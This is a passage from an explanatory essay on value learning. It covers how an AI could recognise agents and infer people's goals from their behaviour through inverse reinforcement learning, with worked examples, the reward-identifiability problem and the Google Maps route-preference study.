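| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is still strong evidence of a goal, because a device would have been unlikely to reach the balloon by chance. This matters for inferring what people want, because they seldom take the best route to it.

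In a more worrying run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. A model in which agents never change goals favoured "device" by about a trillion to one, while one that allowed occasional changes favoured "agent" by an even larger margin. An AI using the stricter model would mistake a person who changed their mind in this way for a device.

The answer also depends on how the observer penalises complicated explanations. If only the length of a program counts, as in the Solomonoff prior, one possible device is a program that contains a planner and a goal. The penalty for explaining an agent as a device then exceeds the penalty for explaining it as an agent by at most the length of that planner, however long the observer watches. The speed prior that Freeman used penalises such a device heavily, because planning takes time. But the calculation doesn't penalise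 agents for the time they spend planning, so almost anything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, and it clearly depends partly on the designer's choices.

Another way to test for agency is to interfere. In a LessWrong discussion of robot vacuum cleaners, one participant imagined lifting an ordinary one off the floor, where its wheels would keep spinning. If its suction unit were replaced with a can of black spray paint, it would paint the floor black. A cleaner that wanted a clean floor, and could work out what had happened, would change its methods until the floor was clean. This test is harder to fool than watching an undisturbed machine, but an AI that only watches has to wait for something else to interfere.

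### Infants, animals, groups and machines

People begin to see goals early in life. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, one-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way did not show this pattern. The first group seems to have expected the circle to reach its goal efficiently. Orseau and colleagues also recognise an agent by its efficient pursuit of a goal.

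*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that the human ability to read other people's motives also leads people to see motives in the wind, the stars and the stock market. Weakening the ability would reduce these mistakes, but people would then misread one another more often. A designer who sets an AI's threshold for what counts as an agent faces the same trade-off. Mistaking a person for a device is the worse error, because the AI then ignores that person completely, whereas an AI that tries to please the weather only wastes effort.

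The same post suggests that people and aliens would misjudge each other's motives however much information they had. A commenter disagreed, arguing that aliens who saw enough labelled examples of people who want to take a walk would learn the concept, apart from some unclear cases. This seems right for walks, but it is less reassuring when nobody is sure what a creature wants, because then nobody can label the examples.

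Animals raise this problem, and they may also lack a clear boundary between beliefs and wants. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, from 2009 or earlier, asks whether the division might be "an accidental byproduct of our evolution" rather than something all rational minds share. Suppose a dog stops barking after its owner punishes it. It may have learned that barking leads to pain, or become less inclined to bark. An AI that is meant to correct a creature's false beliefs and leave its wants alone, as Yudkowsky proposed for people, has to know which of these happened. If there is no fact of the matter, the AI has no false belief to correct. If there is one, the AI could look for it by seeing whether the dog barks again once the owner has gone.

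A group can act with a purpose and still have no consistent wants. Suppose three committee members rank three plans as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. One majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. No utility function can represent these votes, because X would need a higher number than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. The AI would do better to treat the votes as evidence about the three members. But according to a comment on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, people tend to see groups they don't belong to as acting in concert and without disagreement.

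Observers can easily attribute a machine's goal to the wrong party. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a hypothetical robot that shoots a laser at anything that looks blue. It would shoot just as readily at a blue hologram, which no laser can destroy, and this suggests that it isn't trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world. The post calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and suggests that any goal belonged to the people who programmed it. The robot's behaviour is still evidence about those people, just as a thermostat's setting is evidence about the people who live in the house.

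Some machines will pass any reasonable test for agency, but recognising that something has wants does not settle how much those wants should count. AlphaGo's network is an agent by the standard of Orseau and colleagues, yet few people would want a Friendly AI to help it win. In Freeman's design, setting the network's compassion coefficient to zero would prevent this.

### Reading behaviour as a choice from a set of options

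Once the AI knows whom to watch, it can learn from the choices people make, the jobs they demonstrate, the instructions they give and the state in which they leave their homes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes interpreting all of these as choices from a set of options. Often the person doesn't think of the behaviour as a choice. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen to do that rather than let it carry on, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

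In its simpler form, the framework gives the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from the set C:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, which the paper calls the "grounding", translates an option into something the robot would do, because a reward function can score a route across a room but not a sentence or a button press. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. Jeon and colleagues show that using this formula assumes as little as possible about someone whose choices come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best.

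Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off. If she minds about the rug, crossing it is worth −2 to her. If she doesn't, crossing is worth +1 because the robot arrives sooner. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, an owner who minds would switch the robot off with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%, and one who doesn't mind would do so with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the robot initially thought the two equally likely, it should now be 77% sure that she minds. With β = 3, it should be 95% sure.

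Other kinds of evidence differ in the options they involve.

| Evidence | Options the person had | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two courses of action on show | The chosen one is better |
| Demonstration | Every route they could have taken | This route is better than the rest |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The new movement is better than other pushes would have produced |
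| Speech | Everything they might have said | Actions that fit these words are better than actions that fit others |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | The robot did better or worse than they expected |
| State of the surroundings | Every state they could have left | The behaviour that led to this state suited them |
| A reward function written by hand | Every reward function they could have written | It leads to good behaviour where they tested it |

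A demonstration usually gives more information about what a person wants than a comparison does, because it rules out more alternatives. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two routes a robot could take to the same place, one of which crosses a rug. Their answer shows that they dislike having the robot on the rug, but not whether they care about it reaching the destination, since both routes end there. A demonstration of the whole route shows both. In simulations where the robot could choose which kind of evidence to request, demonstrations worked best at the start and comparisons worked best later, for fine-tuning.

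What speech shows about a speaker's wants depends heavily on what the speaker could have said instead. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The same reasoning partly answers Wei Dai's question about the apple, because a man who cared which shop it came from could have mentioned the shop.

People's surroundings are unintended evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues take this idea from a 2019 paper by Rohin Shah and others. If a robot enters a room where a spotless carpet lies across the shortest route, it can infer, without having seen anyone walk there, that people have been going round the carpet and that it should too. The inference fails if somebody laid the carpet that morning, since it would be spotless whether or not people avoid walking on it.

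If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed, the AI can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. The kind of evidence a person gives can also be informative. If an owner switches a robot off instead of nudging it or telling it what to do, that suggests its whole plan was bad rather than some detail. Some signals, such as facial expressions, fit the framework less well because people often don't choose them.

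### Options the person never considered

The AI sees what someone chose, but usually has to guess what else they could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in flashy wrapping and a cheap, plain one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

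Under the formula, if the flashy packet was her only option, she would buy it with probability 1 whatever she wanted, so her purchase is no evidence of her tastes. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks she had two options, and is equally ready to believe that she wants good value or that she wants flashy wrapping. Let the packet she prefers be worth 1 to her and the other −1. With β = 1, one purchase makes the robot 88% sure that she prefers flashy wrapping and three make it 99.8% sure, so watching her for longer makes it more confident of a false conclusion.

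Freedman and colleagues also tested wrong guesses about a person's options in simulated grids that contained patches of lava. They measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options, compared with a robot that knew the right one. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake they tried, so a wrong guess often did no harm. The results were worst when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could take the best route and also left out routes the person did have. The loss then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. For the two most similar kinds of mistake, the largest losses were 1.2 and 1.6.

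In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumed that several shorter routes with less lava were also available. The person's route was the worst of those the robot considered, so the robot concluded that people like lava and long journeys.

If a person does something that is not on the robot's list of options, the robot can at least detect the error and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper had not noticed. Freedman and colleagues also generated most of their option sets at random, whereas real people overlook things for reasons, such as dull packaging. A designer therefore needs to know something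 about human attention as well as what was on the shelf.

### What the person knew

The shopper had less information than the robot, but when an AI learns from records, the people who made the decisions often knew things that nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of the total, and treatment B for everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which computes a reward function from observed behaviour, may rate B as the better treatment and count the doctors as wrong a quarter of the time, even though they were right every time.

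Benac and colleagues tried to measure how much information might be missing. Their method first finds the reward function that best explains all the decisions from the recorded information, and then freezes it. Next, it gives each patient's record an adjustment, which can make a treatment more or less attractive when the patient's readings fall in a certain range. It looks for the smallest adjustments that make the decisions look nearly optimal:

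minimise Σ‖zₙ‖, while keeping the total mismatch between actual and optimal decisions below ζ

Here zₙ is the adjustment for record n, and ζ is the amount of mismatch that the analyst will accept. In practice the program trades off the size of the adjustments against the mismatch instead of enforcing a strict limit. Because the reward function is frozen, the adjustments must explain whatever the recorded information does not. Each adjustment applies to a whole record, so the method penalises a missing fact once even if it influenced ten decisions.

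The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated brain tumour treatment, and real records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. They hid some information. The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden information mattered.

| What the program could see | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
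|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: position, with one turn hidden | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: position, with two linked turns hidden | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: position, with two independent turns hidden | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour: all but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
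| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments are more informative than the improved matches. The match was bound to improve because the method fits each adjustment to the same decisions it then explains, but the sizes increase with the amount of hidden information. In navigation, two linked turns that depend on one hidden fact need about the same adjustment as a single turn, while two independent turns need more than twice as much. In intensive care, adding measurements with little bearing on treatment barely changed the size, but adding the rest cut it by more than half. The doctors may also have relied on unrecorded information, such as how a patient looked.

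The method assumes that the experts acted almost optimally. Careless doctors would also make decisions that don't follow from the records, and the method would treat this as a sign that a lot of information was missing. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between these two explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the doctors or the data. They trusted the doctors, which is reasonable for intensive care but would be less so for most people's everyday decisions.

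### Watching and asking

Many of these ambiguities would disappear if the AI could ask questions. The shopper could say that she never saw the plain packet, and a doctor could say that the patient's blood pressure was low. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its list of options with the person.

Asking also lets the AI choose the situation it learns about. Nadia's neighbour wanted to know whether she cared more about staying dry or about saving money. She cycles on dry mornings either way, so he would learn nothing about this by watching her for a month without rain. He could instead ask what she would do if it rained. Jeon and colleagues describe how a robot can choose among kinds of feedback by calculating how much it expects to learn from each, and they note that it could also consider the person's time.

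But Nadia might say she would cycle, because she likes to think of herself as hardy, and then take the bus. She has to pay the fare or get soaked when she actually travels, but not when she answers a question. Watching her can also reveal habits she would never think to mention, such as always walking round the carpet.

People's words and behaviour sometimes contradict each other. Suppose a man says he wants to finish his novel and then spends the day on the internet. His behaviour suggests that he prefers the internet, despite what he said. An AI could ask him about this, but his answer would be the same kind of evidence as his original statement. To decide how much weight to give his words, the AI needs some view of whether his day online was a choice or a lapse.

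## Computing the goals that explain the behaviour

Even with a full record of what someone did and knowledge of what else they could have done, an AI still has to infer what they wanted. Unlike Freeman's program, practical algorithms search only a limited family of reward functions. They also assume a fixed relation between what people want and what they do.

### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that earns a high total reward. It works well for chess, where a programmer can award 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is less useful to someone who wants a robot to scramble an egg but doesn't know what number to give each state of the egg. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) posed the reverse problem of finding a reward function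 that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for solving it.

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. This is a simplified world made up of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent tries to maximise

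r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The observer knows everything about this world except the reward function. They also know the agent's policy, or at least have samples of its behaviour.

Economists had worked on the same problem earlier. In 1987 John Rust published a model of someone who repeatedly decides whether to replace an engine or keep running it, and used the decisions to estimate the costs behind them. Economists call this approach *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions and finds that they reached much the same formulas for different purposes. AI researchers mostly want machines that can perform a task after seeing people do it, while economists want to predict what people would do if circumstances changed.

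One of their examples is Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show how drivers would respond to a lower tax. In 2022 Kenneth Gillingham and others used the cars that Danish drivers bought and sold under the existing tax to infer what those drivers wanted, then computed what they would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

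This ability to predict behaviour under new conditions is also the main reason for an AI to infer goals instead of copying what people do, since a copied policy does not specify what to do in a state where nobody has acted. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function compactly describes an agent's preferences and remains useful when the problem changes slightly, for instance when new states appear.

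### The first algorithm

Ng and Russell began with an agent that always acts perfectly. If it takes action a₁ in state s, then whatever follows a₁ must be worth at least as much as whatever follows any other action a:

Σ p(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the total discounted reward the agent collects from state s′ onwards, and the sums run over the states that might come next. Each comparison limits which reward functions are possible.

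Suppose a guest is at a party in a house where the kitchen and the study both open off the hall. Each minute he can stay where he is or move to an adjoining room. He always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let h, k and s be his rewards for a minute in the hall, the kitchen and the study, and let γ be one half. Staying in the kitchen is worth k + k/2 + k/4 + …, which is 2k. Being in the hall and then going to the kitchen is worth h + k. Since he stays in the kitchen rather than returning to the hall, 2k must be at least h + k, so k is at least h. He also leaves the study rather than staying there, so by the same reasoning s is at most the average of h and k.

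Many reward functions satisfy both conditions.

| Hall | Kitchen | Study | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | He likes the kitchen |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | He dislikes the study |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | He likes the kitchen and dislikes the other rooms |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | He doesn't care where he is |

The last row fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They dealt with it by choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, this method selects the third row. They also favoured reward functions that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. A large enough penalty on non-zero rewards changes the answer to the first row. All the conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard technique,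 finds the best answer efficiently.

Ng and Russell described these rules as natural heuristics. They are reasonable, but they come from the designer. The guest's behaviour doesn't show whether he just likes kitchens or also hates halls.

The assumption of perfect behaviour causes a different problem. If the guest once strolls out of the kitchen for a minute, the AI must conclude that strolling was as good as staying, so k equals h. If he also once lingers in the study for a minute, it must conclude that all three rewards are equal, and it loses everything it had learned.

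### Three apples

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by giving each reward function a probability. They used the noisy-rationality formula that Jeon and colleagues later applied to many kinds of evidence, in which β measures how reliably people choose the better option.

Consider someone who chooses between an apple and an orange. If the apple is worth d more to her than the orange, the formula reduces to

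P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

The AI starts out considering it equally likely that she prefers apples (d = 1) and that she prefers oranges (d = −1). With β = 1, she would pick an apple 73.1% of the time if she prefers apples and 26.9% of the time if she prefers oranges. Each apple she picks therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers apples by 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72. After three apples, the odds are about 20 to 1, and the AI is 95% sure that she prefers apples.

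The evidence is the same for every row of the next table. Only the assumed β changes.

| β | How often she picks the fruit she prefers | Probability that she prefers apples, after three apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.99997% |

If she picks an orange, that cancels out the evidence from one of the apples. After two apples and an orange, with β = 1, the AI is 73% sure that she prefers apples, the same as after a single apple. If the AI assumed that she always chose perfectly, it would have to reject both hypotheses.

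Only the product of β and d appears in the formula. If the AI watched her choose fruit for years and saw her take an apple 73.1% of the time, it could work out that βd is 1, but it could not tell whether she has a weak preference and chooses carefully or a strong preference and chooses carelessly. How far an AI can learn both β and d is part of the problem of telling wants from mistakes.

### The maximum-entropy method

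Most choices also affect what a person can do next. To handle this, the formula compares the long-run value Q of each action instead of its immediate reward:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Ramachandran and Amir computed V as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step onwards. Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a more consistent version between 2008 and 2010, in which the person's later choices are noisy too:

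V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a))

When β is large, this is close to the value of the best action.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the noisy-rationality formula from a principle about entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Their method describes behaviour by its *features*, such as the minutes a driver spends on the road or the tolls she pays, and treats reward as a weighted sum of them. Many policies would give the same average features as the recorded behaviour. The method chooses the most unpredictable of these policies, which is the one the formula describes, so that it assumes nothing about the person beyond what the averages require.

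The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Begin with some weight for each feature.
2. Work backwards from the future to find V and Q, and from them the probability of each action.
3. Work forwards to find the average features that this policy would produce.
4. Compare them with the averages in the record, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

A driver has two routes home, one ten minutes longer than the other. She takes the longer one on one trip in five, so her average delay is two minutes. If the algorithm starts with a weight of zero on delay, it predicts that she will choose at random, with an average delay of five minutes. This is three minutes too high, so the algorithm makes the weight negative. If it moves the weight by 0.01 for each minute of error, the weight goes to −0.03, then to about −0.053, and settles near −0.139, where the predicted average delay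 is two minutes.

The algorithm can also use the weight to predict her choices between routes she has never driven, which a program that merely copied her past choices could not do. If two such routes differ by only five minutes, the algorithm predicts that she will take the longer one a third of the time.

Rawat and Rust show that this method is almost the same as a standard model in dynamic discrete choice, but the two explain differently why the driver sometimes takes the longer route. In the economists' model, she always makes the best choice, but each option has some extra value that day which the observer can't see, perhaps because she wanted to post a letter. The entropy method treats her choices as simply variable, while Ramachandran and Amir treated the variation as error. Although the predictions are the same, an AI meant to help her should act differently depending on the explanation.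 If she had a letter to post, the AI should leave her alone, and if she made a mistake, it might suggest the quicker road.

### What unlimited data would leave open

The AI can't narrow the possibilities to one reward function even if it knows β, the formula describes people exactly, and it has watched someone long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The five probabilities in each state add up to one, so the AI has only 400 independent numbers to work from. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

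van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give the full set of reward functions that produce the same behaviour as r. Each has the form

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

where h can assign any number to each state. Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. It is like a system of deposits, in which a person receives h on arriving somewhere and hands it back on leaving. Every plan that begins in the same place gains or loses the same total, so the deposits have no effect on which plan is best.

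One simple member of this family, for β = 1, sets the reward for each action to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The exponentials of these rewards are the probabilities themselves, which add up to one. The logarithm of one is zero, so V is zero everywhere and the formula returns exactly the person's behaviour. This works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit to someone's behaviour is no evidence that the AI has found what they want.

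Suppose Maya reaches a junction each morning. The left road leads to a bakery, which is worth 2.2 to her, and the right road leads to nothing she cares about. With β = 1, she turns left 90% of the time. The logarithmic reward function assigns −0.1 to turning left and −2.3 to turning right, as if she liked left turns for their own sake.

The logarithmic rewards cause no problems while the bakery stays where it is. They differ by 2.2, which is how much better the left turn is for her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, in general, every reward function in the family gives the same difference in value between two policies as long as the surroundings and the discount factor stay fixed. An AI that only advised Maya about her present options could use any of them.

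Then the bakery moves to the road on the right. An AI that had found her real reward function would predict that she now turns right 90% of the time. With the logarithmic one, V is still zero everywhere, so the AI predicts that she will keep turning left. It would make the same prediction after any change in where the roads lead, because its reward function is in effect a copy of her earlier behaviour.

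Other changes to a reward function are less dangerous, though each has a case where it matters.

| Change to the reward function | In the same surroundings | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to every reward | No effect | When the person can stop early |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | No effect, once β has changed to match | When the AI compares people |
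| Add deposits (shaping) | No effect | When actions lead somewhere new |
| Use log π | No effect on comparisons between policies | When actions lead somewhere new |

The party example shows the problem with adding a constant to every reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for the hall, kitchen and study explain the guest's movements, and so do −2, −1 and −2. If someone unlocks the front door and going home is worth 0, he will stay in the kitchen under the first set of rewards and leave at once under the second. Watching him move between rooms could not have shown whether he was enjoying himself, which an AI would need to know if it had the power to end or prolong things for people.

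Wei Dai's objection to Freeman rests on the ambiguity that comes from multiplying every reward by the same number. Van der Laan and colleagues note that we can't distinguish the scale of a reward function from the amount of noise using the data, so they fix the noise at one and measure everything in the resulting units. This is harmless for a single person, but doing it for several people would give more weight to those who choose more consistently.

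Shaping has caused failures in simulated robots. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which a four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations. One program, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to distinguish the ant's movements from the demonstrator's and rewards the ant for fooling it. The resulting reward depends on how the ant's body worked during training. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. Another program splits what it learns into a reward and a set of deposits, and keeps only the reward. With this reward, the ant learned to crawl on its remaining legs. The proof that the split recovers the true reward assumes that nothing happens by chance and that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out most of what economists study.

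Economists usually solve this problem by assuming the reward for one action in each state, often that doing nothing is worth zero. Rust's engine model does this. The other rewards can then be calculated. A 2026 study of people who read stories in instalments set the value of giving up on a story to zero, which is plausible because the reader can do something else. But if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong, even though the model still fits the data perfectly. Researchers can detect the error only by observing people in new surroundings.

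### Watching people in different surroundings

If the bakery moves and Maya starts turning right, the AI can reject the idea that she likes left turns. A set of deposits that explains her behaviour on the old roads generally won't explain it on the new ones, because the correct deposits depend on where each action leads. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine a reward function, up to an added constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them. The AI must also be right to assume that the person wants the same things in both environments.

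The AI could wait for such differences to arise. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the agent surprises the person by doing badly, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the AI choose where to watch an expert act. It picks one environment from a fixed list and watches the expert there before picking the next. Some aspects of the reward function don't affect behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there will reveal them. Others have a large effect and need only a few demonstrations. The algorithm first watches the expert in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate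 of the reward function. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about whatever remains uncertain.

Villin and colleagues proved that after the initial phase, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that a longer list does not slow this down. In an environment that isn't on the list, there may be an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove. It comes from aspects of the reward function that matter there but have no effect in any environment the AI could choose.

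They also tested the method in small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, they measured the AI's worst loss over 1,000 environments it had never seen.

| How the AI learned | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Took turns first, then chose | 2.93 | 13.63 |
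| Took turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred rewards from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing helps most when some environments on the list are nearly redundant and others are unusual. But as the last two rows show, an AI that inferred a reward function from a single environment did worse in new environments than one that copied the expert. Inferring goals works better than copying behaviour only if the AI can observe the expert pursuing the same goals in different conditions.

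Another test used 100 random mazes with rewards for reaching certain squares. When the AI chose which mazes the expert would demonstrate, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. In those mazes every goal was walled off, so the expert wandered evenly over the remaining squares, which showed that none of them was worth more than another.

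These experts followed the noisy-rationality formula, with a β that the AI knew. (A wrong β adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal.) The worlds were also tiny and could be rearranged freely. An AI watching people could hardly block them from reaching their goals to see what they did instead. It would have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as a new job or a closed road, and what people want may change at the same time.

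### Route preferences from Google Maps

In the largest published application of IRL, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred what drivers and riders want from a route. They trained their models on 110 million trips over a network of 200 million states, most of which are stretches of road, and their largest reward function had 360 million parameters.

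The main result of *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is a relative improvement of 16 to 24% in route quality, the share of trips in which the suggested route exactly matched the traveller's actual route. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in some cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. These gains are over a system that found the quickest route and applied hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

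The researchers compared several kinds of reward function on car journeys in nine cities. The counts of adjustable numbers are for the worldwide versions.

| Reward function | Adjustable numbers | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest route | None | 40.3% |
| Quickest route with hand-tuned penalties | Tuned by engineers | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on features of the road | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network using the same features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
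| A separate number for every stretch of road | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus a number for every stretch | 360 million | 50.3% |

This is good evidence for part of the proposal to learn by watching. People trade time against hills, traffic, safety and scenery in ways they would struggle to write down. A reward function learned from watching them gave better predictions than the rules engineers had written for these trade-offs, even when it used only a few thousand numbers.

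Most of the improvement, however, came from giving every stretch of road its own number. This number can reflect a pleasant view that no feature describes, but it doesn't show why people like the road, and it is no help with a road that has just opened. The researchers also trained separate reward functions for different regions, and these were less accurate outside the regions they were trained on. Local tastes may differ, but the system probably also learned some information about particular roads.

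The rewards a system infers from behaviour can mix what people want with corrections for errors in its data. Google Maps had a road in Nottingham marked as private because it has a gate, so it sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers went through it, so the system gave that stretch of road a large positive reward. The reward improved the routes by offsetting the map's error, but drivers had no special preference for that road. If someone corrected the map and left the reward in place, the system would overrate the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

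The system also had help that a general-purpose AI would not have. Travellers told it their destination, which was by far the most important thing they wanted, so it only had to learn how they preferred to get there. The road network contained all their options. *IRL in General Environments* points out that IRL algorithms typically assume a world with a finite number of states and often leave open how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. The phone's location and the map do this almost automatically for someone driving with the app open, but nobody has a comparable map of the choices in a friendship or a career.

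Finally, an exact match shows that the system predicted the route someone took, which is not always the best route for them. The trips came from people using Google Maps navigation, so some presumably took a route because the app had suggested it.

### Why more situations cost so much more

Nearly every IRL algorithm has to work out how a person with a given reward function would behave, compare this with the observed behaviour, adjust the reward function, and repeat. Each round involves solving a whole planning problem. With one standard method, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the operations by eight. For 200 million states, each round would take about 10^25 operations.

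The number of states also grows very quickly with the number of variables that describe a situation. If each variable can take ten values, five of them give 100,000 states and ten give 10 billion. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, and later work proved that no algorithm can avoid it for every problem of this kind when the variables are continuous. Rawat and Rust suggest that neural networks may avoid it in practice, as the networks' success at chess and Go indicates, but nobody has proved that they do.

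Road networks are unusually easy to work with because each stretch of road leads to only a few others and a turn always has the same result. Barnes and colleagues used this to divide the world into regions and merge stretches of road with no junction between them. They also used the full noisy formula only for the first few steps of a journey, then switched to an ordinary shortest-path search. With ten steps, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. The researchers suspect that people plan in a similar way, considering nearby options carefully and guessing about the rest. Training the worldwide system still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

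The choice of algorithm made little difference. The new one beat the next best IRL method by 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Older methods would have found nearly the same routes, given enough trips and parameters.

Some newer methods save computation by taking the consequences of each action directly from the recorded data instead of modelling how the world works. Rawat and Rust point out that this relies on people correctly predicting what their actions will lead to. For example, a driver who takes a longer route because she wrongly expects a traffic jam on the shorter one will appear to enjoy the longer drive.

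## Telling wants from mistakes

The methods described so far allow for random slips, but many human errors are systematic, meaning people repeatedly err in the same direction.

The LessWrong post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes what happens if an AI ignores the difference between wants and mistakes. Suppose it assumes that people pursue their goals as well as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent, and looks for the simplest utility function that reproduces their behaviour. People don't behave like AIXI, so the function has to account for their errors as well as their wants. A man who reads only newspapers he agrees with will appear to want to stay misinformed. A donor who would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 will appear not to care about the other 198,000.

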